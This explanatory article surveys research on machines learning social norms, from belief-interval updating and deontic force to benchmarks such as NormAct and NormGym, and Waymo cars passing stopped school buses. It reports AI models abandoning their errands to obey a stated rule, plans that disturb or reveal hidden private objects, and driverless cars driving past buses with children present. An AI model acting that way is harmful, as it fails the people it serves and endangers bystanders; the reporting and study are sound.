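$$\text{Bel}_{\text{new}}(N) = p_1 \cdot \text{Bel}_{\text{old}}(N) + p_2 \cdot \text{Bel}(N \mid d)$$

$$\text{Pl}_{\text{new}}(N) = p_1 \cdot \text{Pl}_{\text{old}}(N) + p_2 \cdot \text{Pl}(N \mid d)$$

The belief given the new evidence comes from the second step:

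$$\text{Bel}(N \mid d) = \frac{\text{Bel}(N \cap d)}{\text{Bel}(N \cap d) + \text{Pl}(d \setminus N)}$$

The numerator is the support for the evidence and the norm together. The denominator is that support plus the plausibility that the evidence holds and the norm doesn't. If a source answers yes with certainty, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0) = 1, and if it answers no with certainty, the fraction is 0/(0 + 1) = 0. The formula for plausibility swaps Bel and Pl and gives the same values in these two cases.

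Suppose a phone has no information about whether talking is permitted in a café. It uses p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, and asks three customers, who answer yes, yes and no. It treats each answer as certain.

| Answer | New belief | New plausibility | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| yes | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | [0.1, 1] |
| yes | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | [0.19, 1] |
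| no | 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.171 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | [0.171, 0.9] |

Two of the three customers said yes, but the phone's interval is still wide, which seems right after three answers. Each certain answer, whether yes or no, narrows the interval by a tenth of its current width, so the width is 0.9³ = 0.729 after three answers and would be about 0.04 after thirty.

The order of the answers matters slightly. If the no had come first, the result would have been [0.19, 0.919]. With these weights, the last of thirty answers counts about 21 times as much as the first. This helps a machine keep up when norms change, but it also gives too much influence to the last people who answer. The researchers checked for this by running their data through the program repeatedly in random orders, and the estimates were close to those from a single pass.

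### What happened in the library and the boardroom

In a first test, the researchers gave the program 30 people's answers from the detection experiment about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four actions appeared in both sets, including running, which people allow on the path but not in the library. The program's estimates approached the actual shares of people who had said yes in each place.

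The follow-up made the task harder by changing the place during learning. Two simulated agents received people's judgements about each room as they moved from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, and counted what it learned there partly towards each room.

| Action and place | People who said it was permitted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
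|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers, library | 95% | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

Agent 1's interval contained the real share for all ten combinations of action and place for which the researchers had data. The agent also correctly remained completely uncertain about computers in the boardroom.

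Agent 2's interval contained the real share in only four of the ten. It rated talking in the library as probably acceptable, because people talk in boardrooms. Its intervals for talking were also narrower than Agent 1's, because it had counted the evidence from the doorway twice. A narrow interval is supposed to show that the machine has enough evidence and doesn't need to ask anyone. Agent 2 was more confident than Agent 1 but more often wrong, and it could not have detected this from its own numbers. The researchers suggest that such an agent could compare its intervals with surveys of human opinion. This would reveal the error, but only if someone had already done the survey.

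Agent 1's intervals were all about 0.37 wide, whether people had agreed unanimously (reading in the library) or split almost evenly (talking there). Judging by these figures, the remaining uncertainty reflects only how much evidence the agent had, and disagreement among people affects where the interval is centred. The paper instead attributes the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among people.

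The test also skipped the two hardest parts of the problem, because the agents had no cameras and the researchers stipulated each agent's level of certainty about its location. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues said that machines of the time could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. They wrote this before today's vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

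The agents also did not learn by observing people. They learned from people's answers about whether an action was permitted, which are much better evidence than behaviour. The method can treat behaviour as endorsement, so that a student who is reading counts as endorsing reading, but it would then misread people who break norms, such as a man shouting into his phone.

Malle and colleagues doubt that a machine could learn norms just by watching people. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. It is also hard to tell a norm from a shared preference, as with the camera over the car park. An observer might guess that queueing for ice cream is a norm, because people queue in much the same way even though each would prefer to go straight to the front, but a machine would have to understand what they want to make that guess. Disapproval is clearer evidence, since a person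 who pushes in gets told off. But people seldom need to express it in a well-behaved community, which is where one would most like a machine to learn. A machine watching a classroom might even conclude that the teacher is breaking the rules, because only she walks about and talks.

They also object to machines that learn only which action earns the most approval. Such a machine can behave properly but can't identify which norm it is following, so it can't detect when two norms conflict or explain how it chose between them.

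### The library call as three norms

Sarathy and colleagues begin their paper with DARPA's library call and find three norms in it. A person should answer when someone calls. A person in a library must not talk on the phone. A person in a library may whisper briefly. They state these in words only, but the notation can express them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{called}(X) &\Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\ \text{answer}(X)\\
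\text{in}(\text{library}, X) &\Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{talkOnPhone}(X)\\
\text{in}(\text{library}, X) &\Rightarrow \mathbf{P}\ \text{whisperBriefly}(X)
\end{aligned}
$$

A program would detect no conflict in these three lines, because it treats answering, talking on the phone and whispering as unrelated symbols. A designer can add the facts that answering a call normally involves talking and that whispering into a phone is a way of talking on it. The first norm then requires something that the second forbids, and the third permits some of what the second forbids.

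People have no difficulty with the third norm because they read it as an exception to the second, but the notation has no symbol for "except". A designer could rewrite the second norm to forbid only talking above a whisper or for longer than a few seconds, but would then have to anticipate every other exception, such as calling an ambulance.

Resolving the conflict between the first two norms requires a priority, which the notation also lacks. The machine shouldn't just follow whichever norm has the higher interval, because this would favour the norm it has the most data on. A phone that had learned the library's rule from a thousand people and the duty to answer a child's school from three would leave the school's call unanswered.

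The person in DARPA's example avoids choosing between these two norms by whispering for a moment, then going outside to talk, where the library's prohibition no longer applies. To find this solution, a machine would have to plan. It would need to know that walking through a door changes the context, that a caller will wait a few seconds, and that it should whisper before leaving. A phone can't walk out by itself, so it would have to ask the caller to hold while its owner goes outside.

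To supply the missing priorities, Malle and colleagues turn the strength of the community's demand into a number, the norm's *deontic force*. In the 2020 version the force runs from −1 for the strictest prohibitions, through 0 for things that are merely permitted, to +1 for the strictest duties. The full description of a norm is then

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

where S is the community, C the context, A the action, D_f the operator with its force, and P the prevalence, or how far the community actually follows the norm. A machine with this information can look for the plan that breaks the norms least.

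Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering an ordinary call has a force of 0.4 and talking on the phone in a library has a force of −0.7. The penalty is 0.4 for ignoring the call, 0.7 for talking at the desk, and almost zero for whispering and going outside, so the machine should whisper and go outside. If the call is from a child's school, answering might have a force of 0.9. A person who couldn't leave the room should then talk at the desk, because the penalty for talking (0.7) is smaller than the penalty for ignoring the call (0.9).

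The 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues describes an algorithm by Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz that also penalizes a breach more the longer it lasts. A machine using it wouldn't need a separate permission for the whisper, because two seconds of whispering would break the rule but incur only a very small penalty.

The 2020 paper adds that a machine should receive a penalty for breaking norms but no reward for keeping them. Otherwise it could collect unlimited rewards for all the bad things it wasn't doing at any moment. The paper also treats efficiency as a norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3, so that a robot can weigh speed against politeness on a single scale.

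All this depends on giving each norm the right force. People largely agree on how to order words like "suggested" and "required", but in 2020 Malle and colleagues were still developing measures of force. Adding up breaches also assumes that enough small ones are as bad as one large one. People may not think that way. Most would probably not accept that enough mild discourtesies to other readers are worse than ignoring a call about an injured child.

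### Teaching a machine its norms

If observation isn't enough, people will have to tell machines some of their norms. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, consider a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot has to separate three pieces of information that a person would take in at once: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot should leave this mug alone, and Casey's ownership is the reason.

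Tan and colleagues built a robot system that stores general rules, such as a ban on throwing away anything that has an owner, along with permissions for particular objects. The rules allow for uncertainty. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the ban applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75, and the robot leaves it alone if this is above a threshold set by the user. The permissions allow for exceptions, so the robot might be free to move everything of Blake's except a favourite pencil.

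The robot can learn a rule from examples by searching for one that covers the forbidden cases and as few of the permitted ones as possible. It can also accept a rule that someone states, which it then narrows to fit the examples it already has. The researchers included this step because people leave out qualifications. "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "not while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anyone's stuff". In a demonstration, one of the researchers stopped the robot as it was about to discard an object. After further interaction, the robot learned who owned what, and it refused when a second person asked it to throw the object away.

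The system can also reason backwards from a reprimand. If the only rule against throwing things away concerns owned objects, and someone tells the robot not to throw away a cup, it concludes that the cup has an owner. A phone that heard "Shh!" could try similar reasoning, but it would have more possible explanations to consider. The person might be objecting to this call, to all calls, or only to the volume.

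Malle and colleagues propose a longer course of training, in which people evaluate what a robot intends to do before it acts. Researchers first survey the community where the robot will work. For a robot nurse, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals. These sources provide a starting set of norms for about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a patient's room. The robot then plays a Norm Learning Game, in which a human teacher describes a situation, the robot proposes a plan and the teacher corrects it, at first in text and later in virtual reality.

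The teacher's corrections address three kinds of mistake. If the robot misjudges the context, the teacher might say, "No, we aren't in the patient room". If it overlooks a norm, the teacher adds it, perhaps that the robot must ask the chief physician before collecting pain medication. If it gets the norms' forces wrong, the teacher tells it which action matters more, for instance that it should announce itself before going through an open door.

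A game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, because a robot can break them there without hurting anyone. This answers some of the objections to learning by observation. But people think of prohibitions less readily than duties, so the teachers may forget to mention them. The game was only a proposal, and it had not been fully tested when the paper was written.

The method handles exceptions by dividing contexts. A robot might start with the norm that it should be quiet in a patient's room, then learn that it should answer when the patient asks a question there. The two norms don't contradict each other, because the second applies to a narrower context. The library call could work the same way, with one entry for when the phone rings in a library and another for when that call is from a school. But the number of contexts grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a visitor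 is present or whether it is night, would divide one room into 1,024 contexts, more than any teacher will go through.

Large collections of norms are a way to share this work. NormBank, which Caleb Ziems and colleagues published in 2023, contains about 155,000 norms and records the circumstances of each one: the setting, people's roles, attributes such as their age, and other constraints such as the country. A small change in these circumstances can reverse the judgement, which a plain list of manners would not show. But NormBank records only what its contributors thought about the situations they were given. A machine still has to recognise which of those situations it is in, which is where Agent 2 went wrong.

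More recent work from Tufts relies partly on conversation. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) argue that neither learning people's preferences nor storing explicit norms may be enough when robots deal with people in practice. People often leave a norm incomplete and settle the details as they go, so a robot should be able to join in. Norms can also help a robot understand what people say. In *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz present a proof of concept in which a robot uses norms to work out which object a speaker means. For example, if a visitor asks for "the mug" and one of the two mugs on the table is obviously someone else's, the robot can infer from the norm about other people's property that the visitor probably means the other one.

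### The spirit of a norm

Suppose a phone has learned all this and silences its ringer on entering a library. When a call comes in, the phone vibrates against a wooden table. The rattle is louder than a soft ringtone, and people several tables away look up. The phone has followed the norm as most people would state it, which is to put phones on silent. A person would pick the phone up at once, or would have left it on a folded coat, because she knows the norm is meant to let people read in peace.

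Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that no existing approach to machine ethics had considered how a machine might capture a norm's purpose, which a rigid reading of the rule often misses. They are particularly critical of using reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, for robots that have to deal with people in real time. They recommend combining methods that learn from data with common-sense inference.

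The rattling phone shows why data might not be enough. Even if people had approved of a phone silencing its ringer in a thousand carpeted rooms, those data would give no sign that a wooden table would be a problem. The phone could avoid the problem if it were also programmed with the facts that the norm is about noise and that a vibrating object makes noise on a hard surface. A survey of what people are allowed to do in libraries would include neither fact, because it would only cover norms.

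A machine that can use the purpose of a norm may also use it as a reason to break the norm. If the rule about phones exists so that people can read in peace, a call at normal volume is harmless when the reading room is empty, and a person might well take one there. A phone could apply the same reasoning but miss somebody sitting behind the shelves, out of its microphone's range, whereas a fixed rule would have kept it quiet. A designer therefore has to decide how sure a machine must be that breaking a rule is consistent with its purpose before the machine may do so. It would be safer to let machines use the purpose to be more considerate than the rule requires, as with the phone on the table, than to let them use it to justify breaking the rule.

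## Can today's AI models work out a norm that nobody states?

The Brown and Tufts researchers expected machines to learn norms one survey or lesson at a time. A vision-language model starts with far more, because it has learned from a vast amount of text, much of it written by people who take for granted that others queue, knock and put things back. If someone asks it how to behave in a library, it will probably answer well. But a machine among people, such as a phone about to ring in that library, has to notice without being asked that a norm applies, usually while it is doing something else.

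In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice unstated norms. In each of 550 simulated scenes, a model gets an ordinary errand, such as going to a rubbish bin across the road. It can reach the bin by using the pedestrian crossing or by walking straight over. The instruction mentions only the bin, but the crossing is visible in the picture.

The model receives a first-person view of the scene, a copy of that view with the objects numbered, and a list of possible actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone or waiting. It writes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model can then look again and continue, for up to three rounds. The scoring checks separately whether the model reached the goal and whether it followed the norm on the way. Only actions count, so a model gets no credit for writing that it ought to use the crossing.

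The researchers then repeated each scene with hints. A broad hint names a general kind of rule, in this case "Please follow traffic rules". The strongest hint states the rule itself, which is to use the crossing.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each went through every scene, for a total of 1,650 trials at each level of hint. With no hint, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in only 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. The broad hint raised compliance to 43.9% and the stated rule raised it to 63.8%, so the models could often follow the norm but usually didn't without prompting.

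The eleven kinds of errand gave very different results. The table shows how often the three models together followed each norm.

| Norm | No hint | Broad hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the road at the crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Speak to the person in the way before taking a toy | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
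| Walk up to a person before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
| Turn off a running tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Put the mop back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the used bowl | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Stay out of someone's bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Leave a friend's drinks alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Offer the seat to a grandparent | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |

The bedroom is the clearest case of a norm that the models could follow when it was stated but didn't infer on their own. In the road case, stating the rule made almost no difference, so something else must have gone wrong. The problem may have been steering, because the models could move to an object but couldn't choose the route.

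The scores for the mop and the bowl partly reflect when a model treats an errand as finished. A model that mops the floor and stops there has broken the norm, because it hasn't put the mop back, but a person might also stop there and tidy up later. Zhao and colleagues give no score for people, who might not do perfectly either.

### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

The models might have broken norms because they didn't know them, or because they didn't notice that the norms applied. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help with the same scenes.

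| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Relevant facts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

In the road example, the relevant fact was that a marked crossing was visible between the model and its destination. Stating facts like this, without the rule, raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, nearly as much as stating the rule did. Gemini must have supplied most of the rules from what it had already learned.

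For each scene, a search program picked the five entries in the NormBank database that seemed to fit best and placed them before the instruction. Compliance rose only to 24.5%. This fits the idea that the model didn't need more norms, but it is weaker evidence because nobody checked whether the entries were relevant. For example, a search about a rubbish bin might have returned five norms about litter and none about crossing roads.

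The scene descriptions also gave the model hints. Mentioning a crossing ahead, out of everything in the picture, suggests that the crossing matters. It would have been useful to compare these descriptions with equally long ones of irrelevant features, such as the colour of the bin, but the researchers didn't do this. The descriptions of the bedroom scenes even included an instruction to consider whether to enter. Those are only 50 of the 550 scenes, so they can account for at most 9.1 points of the 45.5-point rise in compliance.

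Gemini's weak point was therefore probably norm activation. NormPredictor, the small model in the last row of the table, was meant to add this step. It takes the picture and the errand and writes a short note on what matters and which norm might apply, which Gemini reads before planning. When the researchers hid the picture from NormPredictor, the share of trials in which Gemini both reached the goal and followed the norm fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so the notes depended on the scene. But they had trained NormPredictor on 1,100 generated pictures of the same eleven kinds of errand, so it had learned which norms to expect and might not help with a new kind of errand.

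### When the goal and the norm compete

A model that notices a norm can still fail to balance it against its goal. Zhao and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to sort the failures by cause. The tested models failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of all trials without a hint, and in 12.5% with the rule stated. Between the same two conditions, failures from sacrificing the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, rose from 6.8% of trials to 21.9%. Some rise is to be expected, because a model has to notice a norm before it can weigh it against a goal. The labels are also rough. One of the researchers checked 120 of them, with the OpenAI model's answers visible, and agreed with 97.

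The errand about interrupting shows the problem without relying on those labels. The model is lost and has to ask for directions. Some people nearby are deep in conversation, but one is free. When the researchers stated the rule against interrupting, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the models both complied and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, the models obeyed it in half of all trials by asking nobody.

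Every scene has a plan that satisfies both the goal and the norm, and the researchers had verified one for each, so the models did not face a real norm conflict. They gave up one when they could have satisfied both. A phone with the same fault would stay silent in the library and never alert its owner to the school's call.

### Is the trouble in seeing or in reasoning?

An earlier test seems to support a different diagnosis. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 sets of questions about 1,077 clips from a large collection of videos that people filmed from their own point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Stepping in to help would be cooperative, but keeping a distance would be safer. The model has to choose the best of five next actions and the best reason for it, and identify which of the five would be sensible.

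The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models tested date from 2025, so this figure doesn't show what current ones can do. The analysis of their errors should stay useful for longer. The researchers read the models' reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception, such as mistaking one activity for another.

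Rezaei and colleagues attribute the models' failures to reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues say that the greater difficulty lies in identifying the relevant visual evidence. These findings are closer than they sound, because Rezaei and colleagues use "perception" to mean recognising what is in the scene. A model that identifies a crossing but fails to identify it as relevant has made no perception error in that sense. NormAct's error labels also separate misreading the scene from failing to recognise the norm, and the second was more common without a hint.

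The tests also measure different skills. EgoNormia tells the model to choose the most appropriate action from a list, so the model doesn't have to notice that a norm is at stake. It mostly has to judge which norm matters more. Ranking norms wrongly accounted for a larger share of errors in more accurate models, and a larger share still in people. NormAct shows a similar shift when the model gets a hint and no longer has to notice the norm itself.

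The two studies also disagree about retrieval. It barely helped in NormAct, but in EgoNormia it raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. NormAct retrieved general rules, while Rezaei and colleagues retrieved worked examples from similar scenes in their own EgoNormia collection. Five examples picked at random raised the score only to 41.3%. This difference in material could explain both results, because an example from a similar scene shows which features mattered, while a model given a general rule has to identify them itself. However, the two studies also used different models and different kinds of question.

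In a later pilot on 543 EgoNormia questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) found another weakness by adding an option that described something happening in the video. Models chose this option far too often, and their accuracy dropped. Adding a random action had no such effect. The models apparently confused what somebody in the scene was doing with what the person behind the camera ought to do. A robot that made the same mistake in a classroom might start walking about and talking because the teacher does.

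### Picking the right answer and acting on it

Models do best when asked about a norm directly. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) used GPT-4o to help write 30 short stories about five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering, and turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered eight questions about each version, beginning with what the norm was.

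The models averaged 95.3% on the text and 83.6% on the comics. They did worst, with a median score of 75%, on stories in which a bystander scolds other bystanders for not objecting to a breach. They were better at recognising breaches than compliance. Malle and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty for machines that learn by watching.

These scores are far above NormAct's, even though the models are older. But the norms tested are among the best known, and asking about "the norm" reveals that one exists.

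*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) compares how models choose from a list of actions with how they write a plan in the same kind of situation. In its scenarios, a robot perceives that somebody is hiding an object, such as a surprise present on a desk, and is then told to clear the desk. Given three possible actions, only one of which violated privacy, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting chose an acceptable one every time. When it had to write the whole plan, 78% of its plans disturbed or revealed the hidden object. The other models in the main results did so in 71% to 98% of their plans.

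Errors in visual perception cannot explain this, because the models received everything as text, including what the robot supposedly saw and heard. The result also complicates the lesson from NormAct, where putting the facts in writing solved much of the problem. Here the important fact was in writing too, but it came with a list of other objects and a conflicting instruction. Perhaps a model will act on a fact only if the text singles it out, as the descriptions in NormAct did.

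In another part of the test, the appropriate action changed with the context. A robot may start cleaning an empty room, for instance, but not one where people are having a private meeting. The best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most appropriate of three actions 59% of the time. In emergencies, such as a cry for help from a neighbour's flat, all the models in the main results chose correctly between two actions at least 95% of the time. A machine in a library would face almost only everyday cases, but Shen and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder on dramatic ones.

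### Do newer models do better?

Models do much better on some tests. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who work for the robotics company LUDO, put models in charge of a simulated household robot for 750 short episodes. In one, a resident mentions that a blue cup contains wine, and a small child who thinks the wine is juice asks for some. The robot passes only if it moves the cup out of her reach. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of all the episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o.

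Part of that gap is technical, because GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command for speaking, so the residents heard nothing. Astra still did much better when a judge model rated whether the robot had at least attempted something socially appropriate. Averaged over all the episodes, GPT-4o scored about 53% and Astra about 89%.

LUDIUS gives its robot more help than NormAct does. Before each episode, the robot receives a record of the week so far, in which it has always responded correctly. The part of the test devoted to norms, which follows a Korean family's New Year celebrations, also states the household's rules outright. The best models passed 87% of those episodes. They also followed the rules when the researchers reversed them, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed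 under the reversed one. Current models will evidently follow an unfamiliar norm if a household writes it down. That helps at home, but people waiting at a bus stop have no way to give a passing machine their rules.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI model can work out a norm that nobody has written down and that it cannot already know. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers, also worked on the model of silly rules. The AI model plays a newcomer to a simulated café, shop or similar place, where six to ten characters share an arbitrary norm, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and the researchers then test the newcomer in new situations.

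Claude Opus 5 completed its task without any violations in 55.3% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7% of the tests. People reached 88.0%, but that figure is based on the best human performance on each norm, so the average person did worse.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and hardly anything from seeing others keep it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that nobody was allowed to move close to a member of another group. It kept this hypothesis after seeing other characters make 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only when one of its own moves got a red cross. People said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

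This matters for bystanders, who would have to put up with every mistake such a machine learned from. The test is also generous, because the newcomer knows there is a norm to find and every breach brings an immediate, visible penalty. In a library, readers may tolerate a noisy phone for some time before anyone says "Shh!" But real norms are seldom as arbitrary as a zigzag queue, and a model can often guess them from what it has read. NormGym therefore measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar local norm, and gives little evidence of whether it would remember an ordinary one.

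Additional training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

None of these tests puts a model in charge of a physical robot among people. NormAct and LUDIUS leave out motor control and the noise of real sensors, and their scenes last minutes at most. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) comes closest, because it tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, on records of real interactions between people and robots. The model was better than GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, at detecting whether the robot had behaved competently or made an error, but worse at detailed judgements about social attributes. Showing it a picture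 of the scene helped with one task and hurt the other. Weiner and Korpan suggest that such models may cope better with cues they can read directly than with what a person is thinking or feeling, but they call this an initial evaluation.

### Whose norms do the scorers encode?

NormAct uses rules and scoring written by its designers, and reports no survey of whether people follow these norms or demand them of one another. In the bedroom errand, a friend asks the model to help find his ball, which is in a bedroom with the door open. The stated rule is not to enter someone else's bedroom without permission, but the scoring counts any entry as a violation, so a model that asked for permission and got it would still fail. In many homes, refusing to fetch the ball would be odd. A model may therefore score low on this errand because it applied a different norm from the designers', rather than because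 it overlooked one.

Other tests draw on people's judgements, but from narrow groups. EgoNormia's videos show a range of cultures, but Americans decided which actions were right. Two of the researchers set the answers for the comic strips, and two outsiders who checked part of them mostly agreed. Kim and colleagues designed each LUDIUS episode to have one appropriate outcome, and acknowledge that this simplifies situations in which several outcomes would be appropriate.

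Shen and colleagues relied on five raters with doctoral-level education who were familiar with American norms. The raters disagreed widely about a few actions, while the models' ratings of those actions stayed close together. Sarathy and colleagues also found people divided over whether talking in a library is permitted. A single correct answer cannot represent this disagreement. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score well on a test, but a phone that relied on it would have no indication that nearly half the people in the room might disagree.

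## Where have driverless cars broken the rules and customs of the road?

Driverless taxis already carry passengers through ordinary traffic, where people see their mistakes and cameras record them. Some driverless cars have failed to follow rules that apply only in certain situations. Some have followed a rule so rigidly, or driven so cautiously, that they blocked other road users. Others have misread road users' signals or failed to give their own. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, that runs driverless taxis in many American cities, though a smaller operator might do worse without anyone noticing.

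### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The bus driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Until then, cars can legally pass the bus.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street and approached the right side of a stopped school bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. The federal agency, which investigates vehicle defects, opened an investigation on 17 October and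 thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's driverless cars have driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Austin's school district, whose buses have cameras that film passing cars, counted 19. The district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), complained that five of these happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove on.

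Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of the company's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the road. Stopping for a school bus and not obstructing one are both good norms, but the software wrongly put the second first. The norms didn't really conflict, because a bus doesn't need a clear road while children are getting on or off. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from putting the norm against obstruction above the norm of stopping.

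| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Atlanta's schools begin recording cases |
| 20 August | Waymo issues the software that it later recalls |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the remedy in all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's count stands at 19 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| late January | Atlanta's count reaches nine |
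| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes an Austin school bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of the remedy |

The August software can't have caused every violation. Atlanta's cases began in May, and Waymo linked the software to only 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four violations after the remedy, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

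The school bus incident is the best documented of these because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it. The NTSB studies accidents and makes recommendations but cannot punish anyone. Its preliminary report is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before eight in the morning, an empty Waymo car was heading east when it met a bus that had stopped on the opposite side of the road to pick up students. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. While it waited, another vehicle passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.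 The vehicle behind it followed. Altogether six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's remedy dealt with a different fault. This time the car stopped correctly, but a remote assistant then misinformed it. The NTSB does not explain why the assistant said no, and is still determining the probable cause, but the design evidently allowed one wrong answer to send the car forward. NHTSA had asked Waymo five weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what part remote assistants played in deciding whether a car could pass a bus.

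A machine that learned its norms by watching other vehicles would have done no better, because it would have learned that drivers stop for a school bus briefly, if at all. Blad cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. In Malle and colleagues' terms, the rule's prevalence is imperfect but its normative demand is very strong, as Waymo learned from parents' reaction.

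### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA's November 2026 review, RQ26006, is a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed.

The higher count after the software fix does not show that violations became more frequent. The repair was finished only about three months after the faulty software's release, and the period since then is much longer. Waymo's fleet may also have met more buses in that time. According to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the violations became rarer.

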